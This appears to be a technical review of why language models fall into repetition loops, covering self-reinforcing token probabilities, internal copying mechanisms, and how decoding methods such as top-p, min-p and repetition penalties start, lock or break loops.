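As an invented example, a model might give the four tokens of "I love oranges." probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.40 in the first copy and 0.20, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.38 in the second. The average token probability rises from 0.12 to 0.43. Three of the four tokens became more probable, so the rate of increase is 0.75. If "I" is still not the top-ranked token, only "love" and "oranges" are winners, and the winner rate is 0.5.

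In all three sets of sentences, more than 90% of tokens were more probable the second time a sentence appeared than the first. All three quantities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. Even the random strings became more probable as they were repeated.

Sentences from Wikipedia and books reinforced themselves more strongly than random strings. Xu and colleagues then divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by their average token probability in the first copy. The more probable a sentence was at the start, the higher its average token probability and winner rate climbed. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so its sentences start with high probabilities and gain the most from repetition, which helps explain why it loops so often. Sampling tends to produce less probable sentences, and it can also leave a loop by drawing a different token.

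Xu and colleagues found the same rise in a loop that their model had written. Newer models behave similarly. In an example from *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on language models with some of their parameters removed, the probabilities of a repeated sentence quickly approached their maximum. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) points out that the probabilities along a hand-written loop also determine how likely a sampled loop is to continue. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.95, plain sampling completes another copy 36% of the time. At 0.99 per token, this rises to 82%.

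### Whether the confidence is excessive

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may be "too confident" in its context and copy from it as a shortcut. They note that people rarely repeat a whole sentence immediately, and only 0.02% of the sentences in their Wikipedia data repeat the one before. A model that repeats sentences much more often than that is writing text unlike its training data.

The 0.02% is an average over all sentences, though, and most of them don't follow a repetition. Calibration inside a loop depends on how often a text that has already repeated a sentence several times repeats it again. This frequency could be high, because song lyrics, spam and faulty web pages can repeat the same line many times.

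An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is highly repetitive and repeats each sentence with a probability of 0.9, while all other documents repeat a sentence with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Overall, about 0.02% of sentences are repeats, as in Xu and colleagues' data. A reader who knows these rates and has just seen a new sentence should put the probability of a repeat at 0.02%. Once the sentence has occurred twice in a row, the document is about as likely to be repetitive as ordinary, and the probability of another repeat is 43%. After three or more occurrences, it is 90%.

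The reader's probabilities rise steeply and level off, like those Xu and colleagues observed, but they are perfectly calibrated throughout. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove over-confidence. High probabilities inside a loop may be a result of the repetition, since a text that has repeated itself ten times is easy to predict.

Over-confidence, if there is any, is more likely to show up at the first repetition, where the calibrated probability of repeating a sentence is tiny. Even there, the probabilities of individual tokens can mislead. A model that has written "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" has good reason to start its next sentence with "The South Crater is", because many new sentences could begin that way. Greedy decoding can therefore come close to copying the sentence through a series of choices that each look reasonable, although a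 person would be very unlikely to repeat all of it. To find out whether the model gives too much probability to the next word of the old sentence, researchers would need to know how often human writers who have reused the opening go on to reuse the rest. Xu and colleagues' three measures don't show this, because they compare the model's probabilities only with its own earlier ones.

### The same loop with high or low confidence

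If over-confidence were the common cause of loops, we would expect the model to assign high probabilities from the first copy onwards. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested how far confidence can differ when the repeated words are the same. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and report most results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had the model continue each one for up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. The model fell into a loop 82% of the time.

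Mahaut and Franzon kept the openings that led to loops and called them natural prompts. For each one, they made a second prompt by writing out the looping words twice, with nothing before them. The model continued the pattern, as language models often do when the prompt contains examples, so both prompts in a pair led to the same repeated words.

After natural prompts, the model's probabilities were high and its entropy was low from the first cycle. After the copied prompts, the probabilities started much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle. In later cycles, the model became very confident with both kinds of prompt. The same pattern appeared in versions of the model with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

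Some of the early difference comes from the experiment's design. The looping words in a copied prompt often begin mid-sentence, and the model has no context for the first copy. Mahaut and Franzon count this copy as the starting point, although the model didn't generate it. After a natural prompt, greedy decoding picks every word of the loop because it is the most probable next word. The low initial confidence therefore doesn't mean that the model entered a loop on its own while its confidence was low. But the experiment does show that a couple of copies in the context are enough to produce high confidence in words that the model had first given a low probability.

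The two kinds of loop also differed inside the network. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has several hundred attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. After natural prompts, many heads each contributed a little to the next word of the loop. After copied prompts, a few heads contributed strongly and some favoured words that would have broken the loop. Two heads were active in both cases, but after natural prompts their activity peaked later, once the text already contained two copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins for other reasons and then triggers the copying that copied prompts produce immediately.

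They also switched from greedy decoding to top-p sampling after several copies of the loop. With copied prompts, the model mostly kept repeating the same words, even when p was high. With natural prompts, it usually still repeated itself, but the words of the loop changed. The same remedy can therefore affect similar-looking loops differently.

Loops can also follow a period of uncertainty. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Some of these models get stuck repeating a statement. Just before a loop began, the text contained unusually many words at which the next-token distribution tends to have high entropy, such as those a model uses when it starts to reconsider its reasoning. The model also attended more to these words than at other times. The paper attributes the loops to impasses in the reasoning. In these cases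 the next-token distribution became sharp only after the model had run into difficulty, the reverse of the order the over-confidence argument predicts.

### Signs of repetition inside the network

A model's probabilities do not show what in the network produces them. Several recent studies therefore looked for internal activity that accompanies repetition, then changed it to see whether the text also changed.

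Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before a loop began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons, mostly in the middle and last layers, became much more active once a loop started, and their activity grew as the loop continued.

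When Hiraoka and Inui switched these neurons off at the start of the loop, up to 25% of the looping texts stopped looping. With the best settings the figure was 35%, so most loops must also depend on something else. Making the neurons more active caused loops in texts that had none. In one example, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying earlier sentences. Activating randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network.

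Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They amplified features one at a time and kept those that made the output repetitive. Amplifying the kept features together also caused repetition, as expected from how they were chosen. Switching them off was a more informative test. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the repetition score from 0.25 to 0.18 on requests for lists, which tend to provoke repetition. On ordinary questions the score fell only from 0.15 to 0.14.

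*Qwen-Scope* (2026) found features in the model Qwen3-8B that stay near zero in normal text, jump when an endless loop begins and remain high. Suppressing them reduced repetition, and amplifying them caused it. The features were also active when a user asked the model to repeat a question or when it copied out the options of a multiple-choice test. They seem to represent copying in general, which is often what the model should do, so the researchers decided against training the model to suppress them.

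Harmful loops may still differ from ordinary copying in a model's earlier layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, provoked loops with manipulated images and prompts. They found signs of these loops in the first four layers, but legitimate repetition did not show the same pattern. Suppressing the activity they identified cut the share of looping outputs by 57% on average. It is less clear whether spontaneous loops show the same early signs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared 23 models from four families and found that repetition involves a small set of internal components in each, with patterns that partly correspond across families.

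These findings fit a copying mechanism better than they fit general over-confidence. Copying raises the probability of tokens that followed the same words earlier in the text and can make one of them the most likely next token, whereas general over-confidence need not change which token is most likely.

Researchers disagree about why models learn to copy so persistently. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. Some researchers attribute loops to the training text, because models trained on more repetitive text also write more repetitively. Others attribute them to the trained network, especially to attention heads that match the current words to an earlier occurrence and copy what came next. The paper notes that nobody has yet measured repetition in the same way across a wide range of independently trained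 models. The cause matters for the over-confidence argument because, if the training text contains many long repetitions, a model that assigns high probability to a loop continuing may be predicting that text accurately.

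## Decoding experiments: greedy choice, temperature and truncated sampling

Another way to test the over-confidence argument is to keep a trained model fixed and change only how a program picks words from its predictions. The model still gives the same probabilities in any given context, so any change in the output must come from how the program picks words and from the new contexts those words create.

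### Penalising replies that fit every message

Li and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on chatbots. The usual rule picks the reply Y with the highest log p(Y | X), where X is the user's message. Li and colleagues replaced it with a rule called maximum mutual information, which picks the reply that maximises

log p(Y | X) − λ log p(Y).

Here p(Y) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Generic replies are fairly probable after any message, so they get the largest penalty. Suppose that "I don't know" has a probability of 10% after "How old are you?" and 0.5% overall, while "Twenty-five" has probabilities of 3% and 0.01%. The usual rule picks "I don't know". With λ at 0.5, "I don't know" scores 0.35 and "Twenty-five" scores 1.10, so the new rule picks "Twenty-five".

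By Bayes' theorem, the rule is equivalent to maximising (1 − λ) log p(Y | X) + λ log p(X | Y). The second term favours replies that make the message easier to guess.

The first form, which subtracts log p(Y), penalises fluent sentences as well as generic ones and sometimes led to ungrammatical replies, so Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words. The second form needs another network, trained to predict messages from replies, and can score only complete replies. Li and colleagues therefore generated candidate replies using beam search with a width of 200, then reranked them. Jiang and de Rijke point out that this takes much longer than ordinary decoding.

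On Twitter conversations, the second form raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270 and BLEU from 4.3 to 5.2. On film dialogue, four stock sentences made up 32% of the ordinary model's replies. The first form raised distinct-2 there from 0.014 to 0.066. Human judges also preferred the second form's Twitter replies on average, although they were instructed to favour specific replies over generic ones.

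The reranked replies all came from the ordinary model's list, so the model had learned to produce specific answers but ranked them too low for the usual rule to select them. Searching more thoroughly for the most probable reply also made the replies less varied. On the Twitter data, distinct-2 was 0.148 with greedy decoding and 0.107 with the wide beam search.

### Loops from the top, nonsense from the tail

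Holtzman and colleagues compared many decoding methods on one model, GPT-2 Large. Under greedy decoding, 74% of its passages ended in a loop, compared with 0.2% under plain sampling. The table shows results for the methods between these extremes.

| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | Overlap between passages | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% | 0.31 | – |
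| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.3% | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.32 | 0.97 |

The overlap column uses Self-BLEU, which scores each passage by the word sequences it shares with the others. The last column, HUSE, measures how hard it is for a classifier to separate human from machine text using only the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each passage seems. For each method, 20 people rated each of 200 passages. Truncated text at first scored close to zero because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed a tenth of the full distribution back in for this test, so the HUSE scores for top-k and top-p apply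 to a milder truncation than the other columns do.

Beam search and plain sampling, the two extremes, fail in opposite ways. Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the Spanish name of a Mexican university until the text ended. Plain sampling continued the same opening incoherently, with "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a quotation that began "Lunch, marge".

Always choosing very probable tokens causes the loops, and sampling from the long tail of improbable ones causes the incoherence. Top-k sampling has trouble avoiding both because it keeps a fixed number of tokens, while the number of reasonable next words varies. After "She walked into the", hundreds of nouns might fit, and a k of 40 removes most of them. After "The capital of France is", the same k keeps dozens of wrong answers and makes each slightly more probable. Top-p sampling keeps more tokens when the probability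 is spread out and fewer when it is concentrated. However, it scored only slightly higher on human-likeness than top-k with a well-chosen k, at 0.97 against 0.94 for k = 640.

One comparison in the table supports the over-confidence argument. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 with k at 40 raised the share of looping passages from 0.8% to 8.9%, so sampling from sharper distributions causes more loops. But the experimenters sharpened these distributions themselves, so the result doesn't show that training had made the model's distributions too sharp.

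### Cut-offs that depend on entropy or confidence

Researchers later tried to place the cut-off more precisely. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) proposes that in natural text, each word's surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability) should be close to the entropy of the distribution it comes from. Typical sampling therefore ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a threshold.

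In the toy distribution for "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.21, and the surprisal is 1.11 for "the" and 0.82 for "all". Typical sampling ranks "the" first because its surprisal is closer to the entropy. With a threshold of 0.3, it keeps only "the" and removes "all", the most probable word. This can prevent a stock phrase from being chosen merely because it is the most common option. Typical sampling is less useful once the text is in a loop. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 and the favoured token's surprisal is 0.03, which is far closer to the entropy than the others, so that token still ranks first.

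In tests on summaries and stories, typical sampling matched top-k and top-p in quality and produced fewer repetitions. The paper also found that, on human text, the gap between a model's surprisal and its entropy centres on roughly zero. This is evidence against general over-confidence, because an over-confident model's surprisal would be higher than its entropy on average.

Eta-sampling, which Hewitt, Manning and Liang introduced in 2022, removes every token whose probability is below a threshold η. The threshold depends on the entropy H:

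η = min(ε, √ε · e^(−H)).

With ε set to 0.0009, eta-sampling's threshold is 0.0009 for a sharp distribution with an entropy of 0.17. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the threshold falls to 0.00003, and eta-sampling keeps all 1,000. Hewitt and colleagues describe truncation as undoing a kind of smoothing. In their account, a model's distribution resembles the true one with a little probability spread over everything else, because the model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Their human raters found long texts from eta-sampling more plausible than those from earlier methods.

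Mirostat, which Basu and colleagues published in 2020, adjusts the cut-off as the text grows to keep surprisal near a target set by the user. In the simpler of its two versions, the program removes all tokens above a surprisal limit, draws one of the rest and compares its surprisal with the target. The limit rises after a token that was too predictable, which lets in rarer tokens, and falls after one that was too surprising. Suppose the target is 3 bits and the limit is 6 bits, which removes tokens with a probability below 1/64. If the program draws a token with a surprisal of 1 bit, an adjustment rate of 0.1 raises the limit to 6.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1/74. Basu and colleagues found that with a small k or p, text became more predictable and repetitive as it got longer, while with a large k or p it became less predictable and less coherent. Mirostat kept the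 text's perplexity near the target.

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) designed min-p sampling for high temperatures. The method, described in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one, usually 0.05 or 0.1. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, which a temperature of 3 lowers to 34.4%. At that temperature, top-p sampling still allows "water" and "a", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

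Min-p can do this because temperature changes the ratio between two probabilities predictably. A temperature of 3 replaces the ratio with its cube root, so a cut-off at a tenth of the top probability removes every token that was originally less than a thousandth as probable as the top one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

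| Method | Temperature 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Eta-sampling | 32.6% | 27.0% | 0.5% | – |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p's scores fall least as the temperature rises, but top-p at 0.7 has the highest score in the table. Nguyen and colleagues also report results on GPQA, a test of difficult four-option science questions, where min-p scored 26% and top-p 6% at a temperature of 2. Guessing would score 25%, so this comparison mainly shows that the model could still produce a readable answer with min-p.

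### The dispute over min-p

The min-p paper was one of the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined its evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that min-p improves neither quality nor diversity.

Their most serious objections concern the human ratings. The original analysis left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the scores collected. It also pooled every condition into a single test, including one in which top-p had a threshold of 0.1, which makes it almost greedy. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity condition, comparing min-p with plain sampling and top-p at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests. After they corrected for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at a temperature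 of 3 remained significant. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a new human study with different settings and longer reading times. By Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, min-p led only in conditions where its own ratings were lower than in other conditions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, using versions of each model with and without further training after pretraining. When they tried the same number of settings for every sampler, the best scores were nearly identical. A second run with a different prompt format favoured min-p for two models.

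When another language model judged the texts, the paper reported the higher of two available scores for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%). Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim that more than 54,000 software repositories used min-p, because it rested on a text search with many false matches.

In a later version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures because users often choose a temperature first. They acknowledge that min-p and top-p perform about equally at temperatures up to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may help at high temperatures, where all the methods do worse. The two positions are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest. Min-p limits the damage from a high temperature, but someone who is free to lower the temperature has little to gain from min-p.

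### Choosing tokens by the entropy that follows

All these rules look only at the next token, although a token that seems reasonable can lead into a loop or into nonsense a few words later. In January 2026, Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, proposed a method called EPIC that also considers the next few steps. For each candidate token y, it estimates H(y), the total entropy of the model's predictions over the next four tokens or so. It then changes the token's probability q(y) to a value proportional to

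q(y) · exp(−α H(y)).

A positive α favours tokens that lead to predictable text, and a negative α favours tokens that lead to less predictable text. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and their lookahead entropies are 4 and 8. With α at 0.2, their probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. Ahmed and Singh choose α so that the average lookahead entropy of the model's choices matches the average for human text. α is therefore negative when the model is too predictable for the task and positive when it is too erratic.

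Estimating H(y) for the whole vocabulary would take tens of thousands of extra model runs at every step. EPIC uses upper and lower bounds on the entropy to rule out candidates that cannot be selected, which typically leaves about four to evaluate.

Ahmed and Singh had a language model judge stories from each method against stories from min-p at a temperature of 1.5. EPIC won 58% of its comparisons, top-k 54%, top-p 51% and typical sampling 43%. Sampling at the same temperature without truncation won none, and its stories were almost always gibberish. EPIC's stories overlapped with one another less than those of the other truncation methods did, and about as much as human stories did.

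On GSM8K, EPIC answered 85.4% of a random subset of questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for greedy decoding and 74.4% for top-p. The accuracies in this test are all multiples of 1/82, which suggests that the subset contained only 82 questions. If so, EPIC beat greedy decoding by five questions, too few to be confident that it is better. Greedy decoding beat all the other established methods, so always taking the top-ranked token can work well when a problem has one right answer.

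### Why reasoning models loop at low temperatures

Loops have become a practical problem again with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine such models problems from a mathematics contest for school students. They generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

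Every model looped under greedy decoding, and higher temperatures removed most of the loops. Smaller models looped more. DeepSeek had trained versions of Qwen on its own model's answers, and under greedy decoding the version with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for the version with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, but QwQ-32B, the teacher model that had produced its training answers, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to errors in learning.

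These errors need not come from over-confidence. Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to find its way through star-shaped maps, in which a path runs from a start point to a hub and then along one of five branches to a goal. In the training examples, each step moved towards the goal with a probability of 0.7 and jumped back to the start with a probability of 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but finding the right branch is hard. A network that cannot tell the branches apart does best by splitting the 0.7 equally among them, at 0.14 each. The jump back, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding goes back and forth between the start and the hub.

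Such a network is less certain than the process it learned from, with an entropy of 1.74 at the hub compared with 0.61 for the training examples. It assigns exactly the right probability to the jump back. The trained network behaved much as expected from this reasoning. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, whereas picking a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time.

A second experiment removed the difficult choice. In the training examples, each walk took a random branch and returned to the start after reaching the wrong end, so the correct probability for each branch was 0.2. The network's probabilities were slightly uneven, and its top-ranked prediction was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub. That was enough to make greedy decoding enter its most-visited branch about 12 times per walk and reach the goal only 44% of the time. The network succeeded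 about 99% of the time at every temperature above zero that Pipis and colleagues tried.

Raising the temperature worked well in this second case because the probabilities were nearly right. At a temperature of 1, the walks averaged 29.6 tokens, close to a perfect learner's 29.9. It works less well when the network has failed to learn the right move. In a version of the first experiment whose training examples sometimes followed wrong branches, the network reached the goal 72% of the time at a temperature of 1. Its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

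Raising the temperature also had limited benefits for the reasoning models. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 models seldom looped, but they still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues cut off one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping answers just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and its teacher. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the student's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, only eight of the student's did.

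Pipis and colleagues found a separate cause for the growing confidence inside a loop. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the network's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as it kept looping. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A small amount of repetitive training text can thus make a model more likely to continue a loop, as in the invented example of the repetitive documents above.

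### What the need for truncation implies

GPT-2 Large looped in most of its greedy passages and almost never when sampled, so the sharpness of its distributions was not sufficient to cause loops. The map experiments add that sharpness isn't necessary either, since greedy decoding looped at a hub where five branches had almost equal probabilities. (Repetition penalties, which lower the probability of tokens already in the text, are another way to change the output without retraining.)

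Truncation gives evidence about the tail of the distribution. If all of a model's probabilities were correct, plain sampling would produce text with the same statistics as human writing, and removing the tail would only make it less varied. But removing the tail brings GPT-2's text closer to human text, so the model must give improbable tokens too much probability. A generally over-confident model would instead give its favoured tokens too much probability and leave too little for the tail.

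A model could also be over-confident about its top-ranked tokens, as in the earlier example with nonsense words. Decoding experiments cannot rule this out, because they do not measure how often those tokens are right.

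## When a repetition loop can end, and what repetition penalties do

A loop lasts only as long as the program keeps picking the next repeated token. The chance of that depends on the token's probability and on which alternatives the decoding method keeps. Sharp distributions can therefore make a loop last longer, whatever started it.

### How long a loop lasts

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calculates the chance that a loop, once begun, will continue. Because the tokens in a loop follow a known pattern, researchers can repeat a passage by hand and read off the model's probability for each token.

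Suppose the passage has L tokens, and the decoding method picks them with probabilities q₁ to q_L. The chance of one more full copy is

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L.

The probability of several more copies is the product of the probabilities of each copy. If the passage has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.95, plain sampling produces one more copy with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and five more with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%.

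If Q stays at 60%, the loop continues for another 1.5 copies on average. If each token's probability is 0.999, Q is 99% and the loop continues for about 99 more copies on average, or nearly 1,000 tokens. In practice, self-reinforcement raises the probabilities from copy to copy. If they approach 1 quickly enough, even plain sampling has some chance of never leaving the loop.

### When truncation removes the exit

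Top-p sampling can make a loop impossible to escape, which Chen and Wang call a lock. When p is 0.9, a loop token with a probability of 0.95 is the only token kept, so the program always picks it. In the ten-token example, the chance of five more copies rises from 8% to 100%, and the loop runs until the program reaches its length limit.

For any p above one half, top-p keeps only a given token exactly when that token's probability is at least p. That token must be the most probable, because all the others together have a probability below one half. If the loop token's probability is below p, top-p keeps at least one other token. The rule fails for smaller values of p. With p at 0.4 and a loop token at 0.42, another token could have a probability of 0.5, and top-p would keep only that other token.

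A loop is locked only if every token in it is locked. Suppose nine of the ten tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.8. Top-p then keeps at least one alternative to the tenth token, and rescaling raises the tenth token's probability to at most 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The text therefore has at least an 11% chance of leaving the loop each time the loop repeats.

Greedy decoding locks a token whenever it ranks first. Min-p with a cut-off of 0.1 locks the top token when the runner-up is less than a tenth as probable, which can happen when the top token has a probability of 0.6 and many tokens share the rest. Lowering the temperature before truncation also makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of about 0.82 is enough to lock a token under top-p 0.9.

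A calibrated model can also get stuck in a endless loop. Suppose that people who have repeated a line many times repeat it again 95% of the time. A calibrated model would give the line's first token a probability of 0.95 and the rest of the line a probability close to 1. People would stop after another 19 copies on average, but the model would never stop under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, because only the tokens that continue the loop would be kept.

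Chen and Wang tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. For each model, they took 150 passages, including sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia, and repeated each one up to 200 times. They counted a passage as locked if every token in its last ten copies was locked. Between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked under top-p 0.9, depending on the model, and none were under plain sampling. Because the researchers supplied the copies, these figures don't show how often loops begin.

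A loop can also run to the length limit without a lock. Chen and Wang gave two models 24 prompts asking for structured output, such as tables, lists and JSON (a text format for data). Each model answered every prompt 15 times, with a limit of 3,000 tokens per answer. The table shows how many of each model's 360 answers looped until the limit.

| Decoding | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6 with truncation | 59 | 54 |
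| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation makes every lock impossible, yet most of the endless loops remained. Raising the temperature to 1 helped much more. As in the GPT-2 experiments, sharpening the distributions through the decoding settings led to more loops. With its own probabilities, at a temperature of 1, Llama never looped to the limit. (It also did the task less well, producing 47% of the requested items on average instead of 66%.)

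### Presence, frequency and multiplicative penalties

Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Unlike temperature, they can change which token ranks first, so they can end a loop under greedy decoding.

A presence penalty subtracts the same number from the logit of every token that has appeared, however often it has appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts a number for each appearance, so with a penalty of 0.5, a token that has appeared six times loses 3 from its logit.

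Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the multiplicative penalty in *CTRL*, a paper about a language model of that name. They wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without its loops. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling risks a wrong answer. They used greedy decoding and divided the logits of tokens that had already appeared by about 1.2.

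Dividing a negative logit by 1.2 moves it closer to zero and makes the token more probable, which is the opposite of what a penalty should do. Programs now usually multiply negative logits and divide positive ones. Hollows (2026) shows in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* that even with this fix, adding the same number to every logit changes the effect of the penalty, although it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

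In the toy example, "all" has a logit of 1.70 and a probability of 0.44. If only "all" has appeared before, a penalty of 1.3 lowers its logit to 1.31 and its probability to 0.35. If we first add 10 to all four logits, the same penalty lowers the logit of "all" from 11.70 to 9.00 and its probability to 0.05.

Hollows tested this on five real models, running each twice with greedy decoding and a penalty of 1.3. One run added 5 to every logit and the other subtracted 5. Between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs. Most of these differences followed from an early one, since texts rarely match again once they diverge. With a presence penalty, the two runs were identical.

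The multiplicative penalty also damages text that requires repetition, such as JSON, which uses the same quotation marks, commas and brackets again and again. A penalty of 1.3 lowers a logit of 20 by 4.6. If the token was 100 times more likely than one that has not yet appeared, that is enough to cancel out the difference. On 200 JSON tasks, Hollows found that a penalty of 1.3 cut the share of valid answers from 97% to 23%, while a penalty of 1.1 left it at 95.5%.

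### Why a fixed penalty can fail

Top-p 0.9 locks a loop token when its probability q is at least 0.9, because sampling then excludes every other token. This threshold corresponds to log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), of 2.2. A penalty that subtracts d from the token's logit lowers its log-odds by d if no other token is penalized, and by less if its rivals are penalized too. Top-p 0.9 therefore still locks the token if its original log-odds were at least 2.2 + d.

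A penalty of 1 thus raises the probability at which a lock is certain from 0.9 to 0.961, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9945. In Chen and Wang's tests, the typical log-odds after 200 copies ranged from 6 to 18 across the models. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 0.9975, which is above 0.9945, so a penalty of 3 could not have broken a lock even at the low end of that range.

Developers do recommend penalties of this size. In the forum post *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel quotes a recommendation for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that combines a presence penalty of 1.5 with a top-p of 0.95. These settings may prevent some loops from starting, but they cannot end a loop once every token in it has a probability of at least 0.988.

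A penalty that keeps growing eventually overcomes any fixed lead. Suppose a loop token has log-odds of 10 and its alternatives have not yet appeared. A frequency penalty of 0.5 per occurrence ends the loop after about 16 copies, having lowered the log-odds by 8. This is guaranteed only if tokens not yet in the text keep some minimum share of the probability, because only they are sure to escape the penalty.

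Many programs count only recent tokens, which limits how large the frequency penalty can get. By default, llama.cpp, which many people use to run open models on their own computers, counts only the last 64. In a loop of 16 different tokens, each appears four times in that window, so at 0.5 per occurrence, the penalty on each token never exceeds 2.

The table shows the share of passages that stayed locked in a repetition loop in Chen and Wang's tests, from the lowest of the eleven models to the highest.

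| Decoding | Passages still locked |
|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 71–100% |
| With presence penalty 1 | 19–100% |
| With frequency penalty 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| With mild multiplicative penalty, last 64 tokens | 7–99% |
| With strong multiplicative penalty, last 64 tokens | 0–35% |
| With frequency penalty, whole text | 0% |

The low figures for the presence, frequency and mild multiplicative penalties all come from one model, Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, these three penalties left at least 31% of the passages locked.

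A frequency penalty over the whole text ends every repetition loop, but it also penalises commas and common words more and more as the text grows. In the structured-output test, Llama-3.1-8B produced 66% of the requested items, but only 43% with a penalty of just 0.1 per occurrence over the last 4,096 tokens.

### Penalising continuations instead of tokens

A penalty called DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", tries to avoid this damage. It penalises a token only if choosing it would continue a run of tokens that the text already contains. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe the method, which Weidmann had proposed in 2024. For each candidate token, the program looks for earlier places where that token came next and measures how many of the preceding tokens match the current end of the text. If the longest match has n tokens, the penalty is

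0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2),

with the usual settings. Matches shorter than two tokens carry no penalty.

Suppose each word and full stop in the crash loop counts as one token. After "We're going to crash. We're going to", the last three tokens match the first three, which were followed by "crash". The penalty on "crash" is then 1.4, which a confident model can easily overcome. After one more copy of the sentence, the match is eight tokens long and the penalty is 23, which divides the odds of "crash" by about ten billion.

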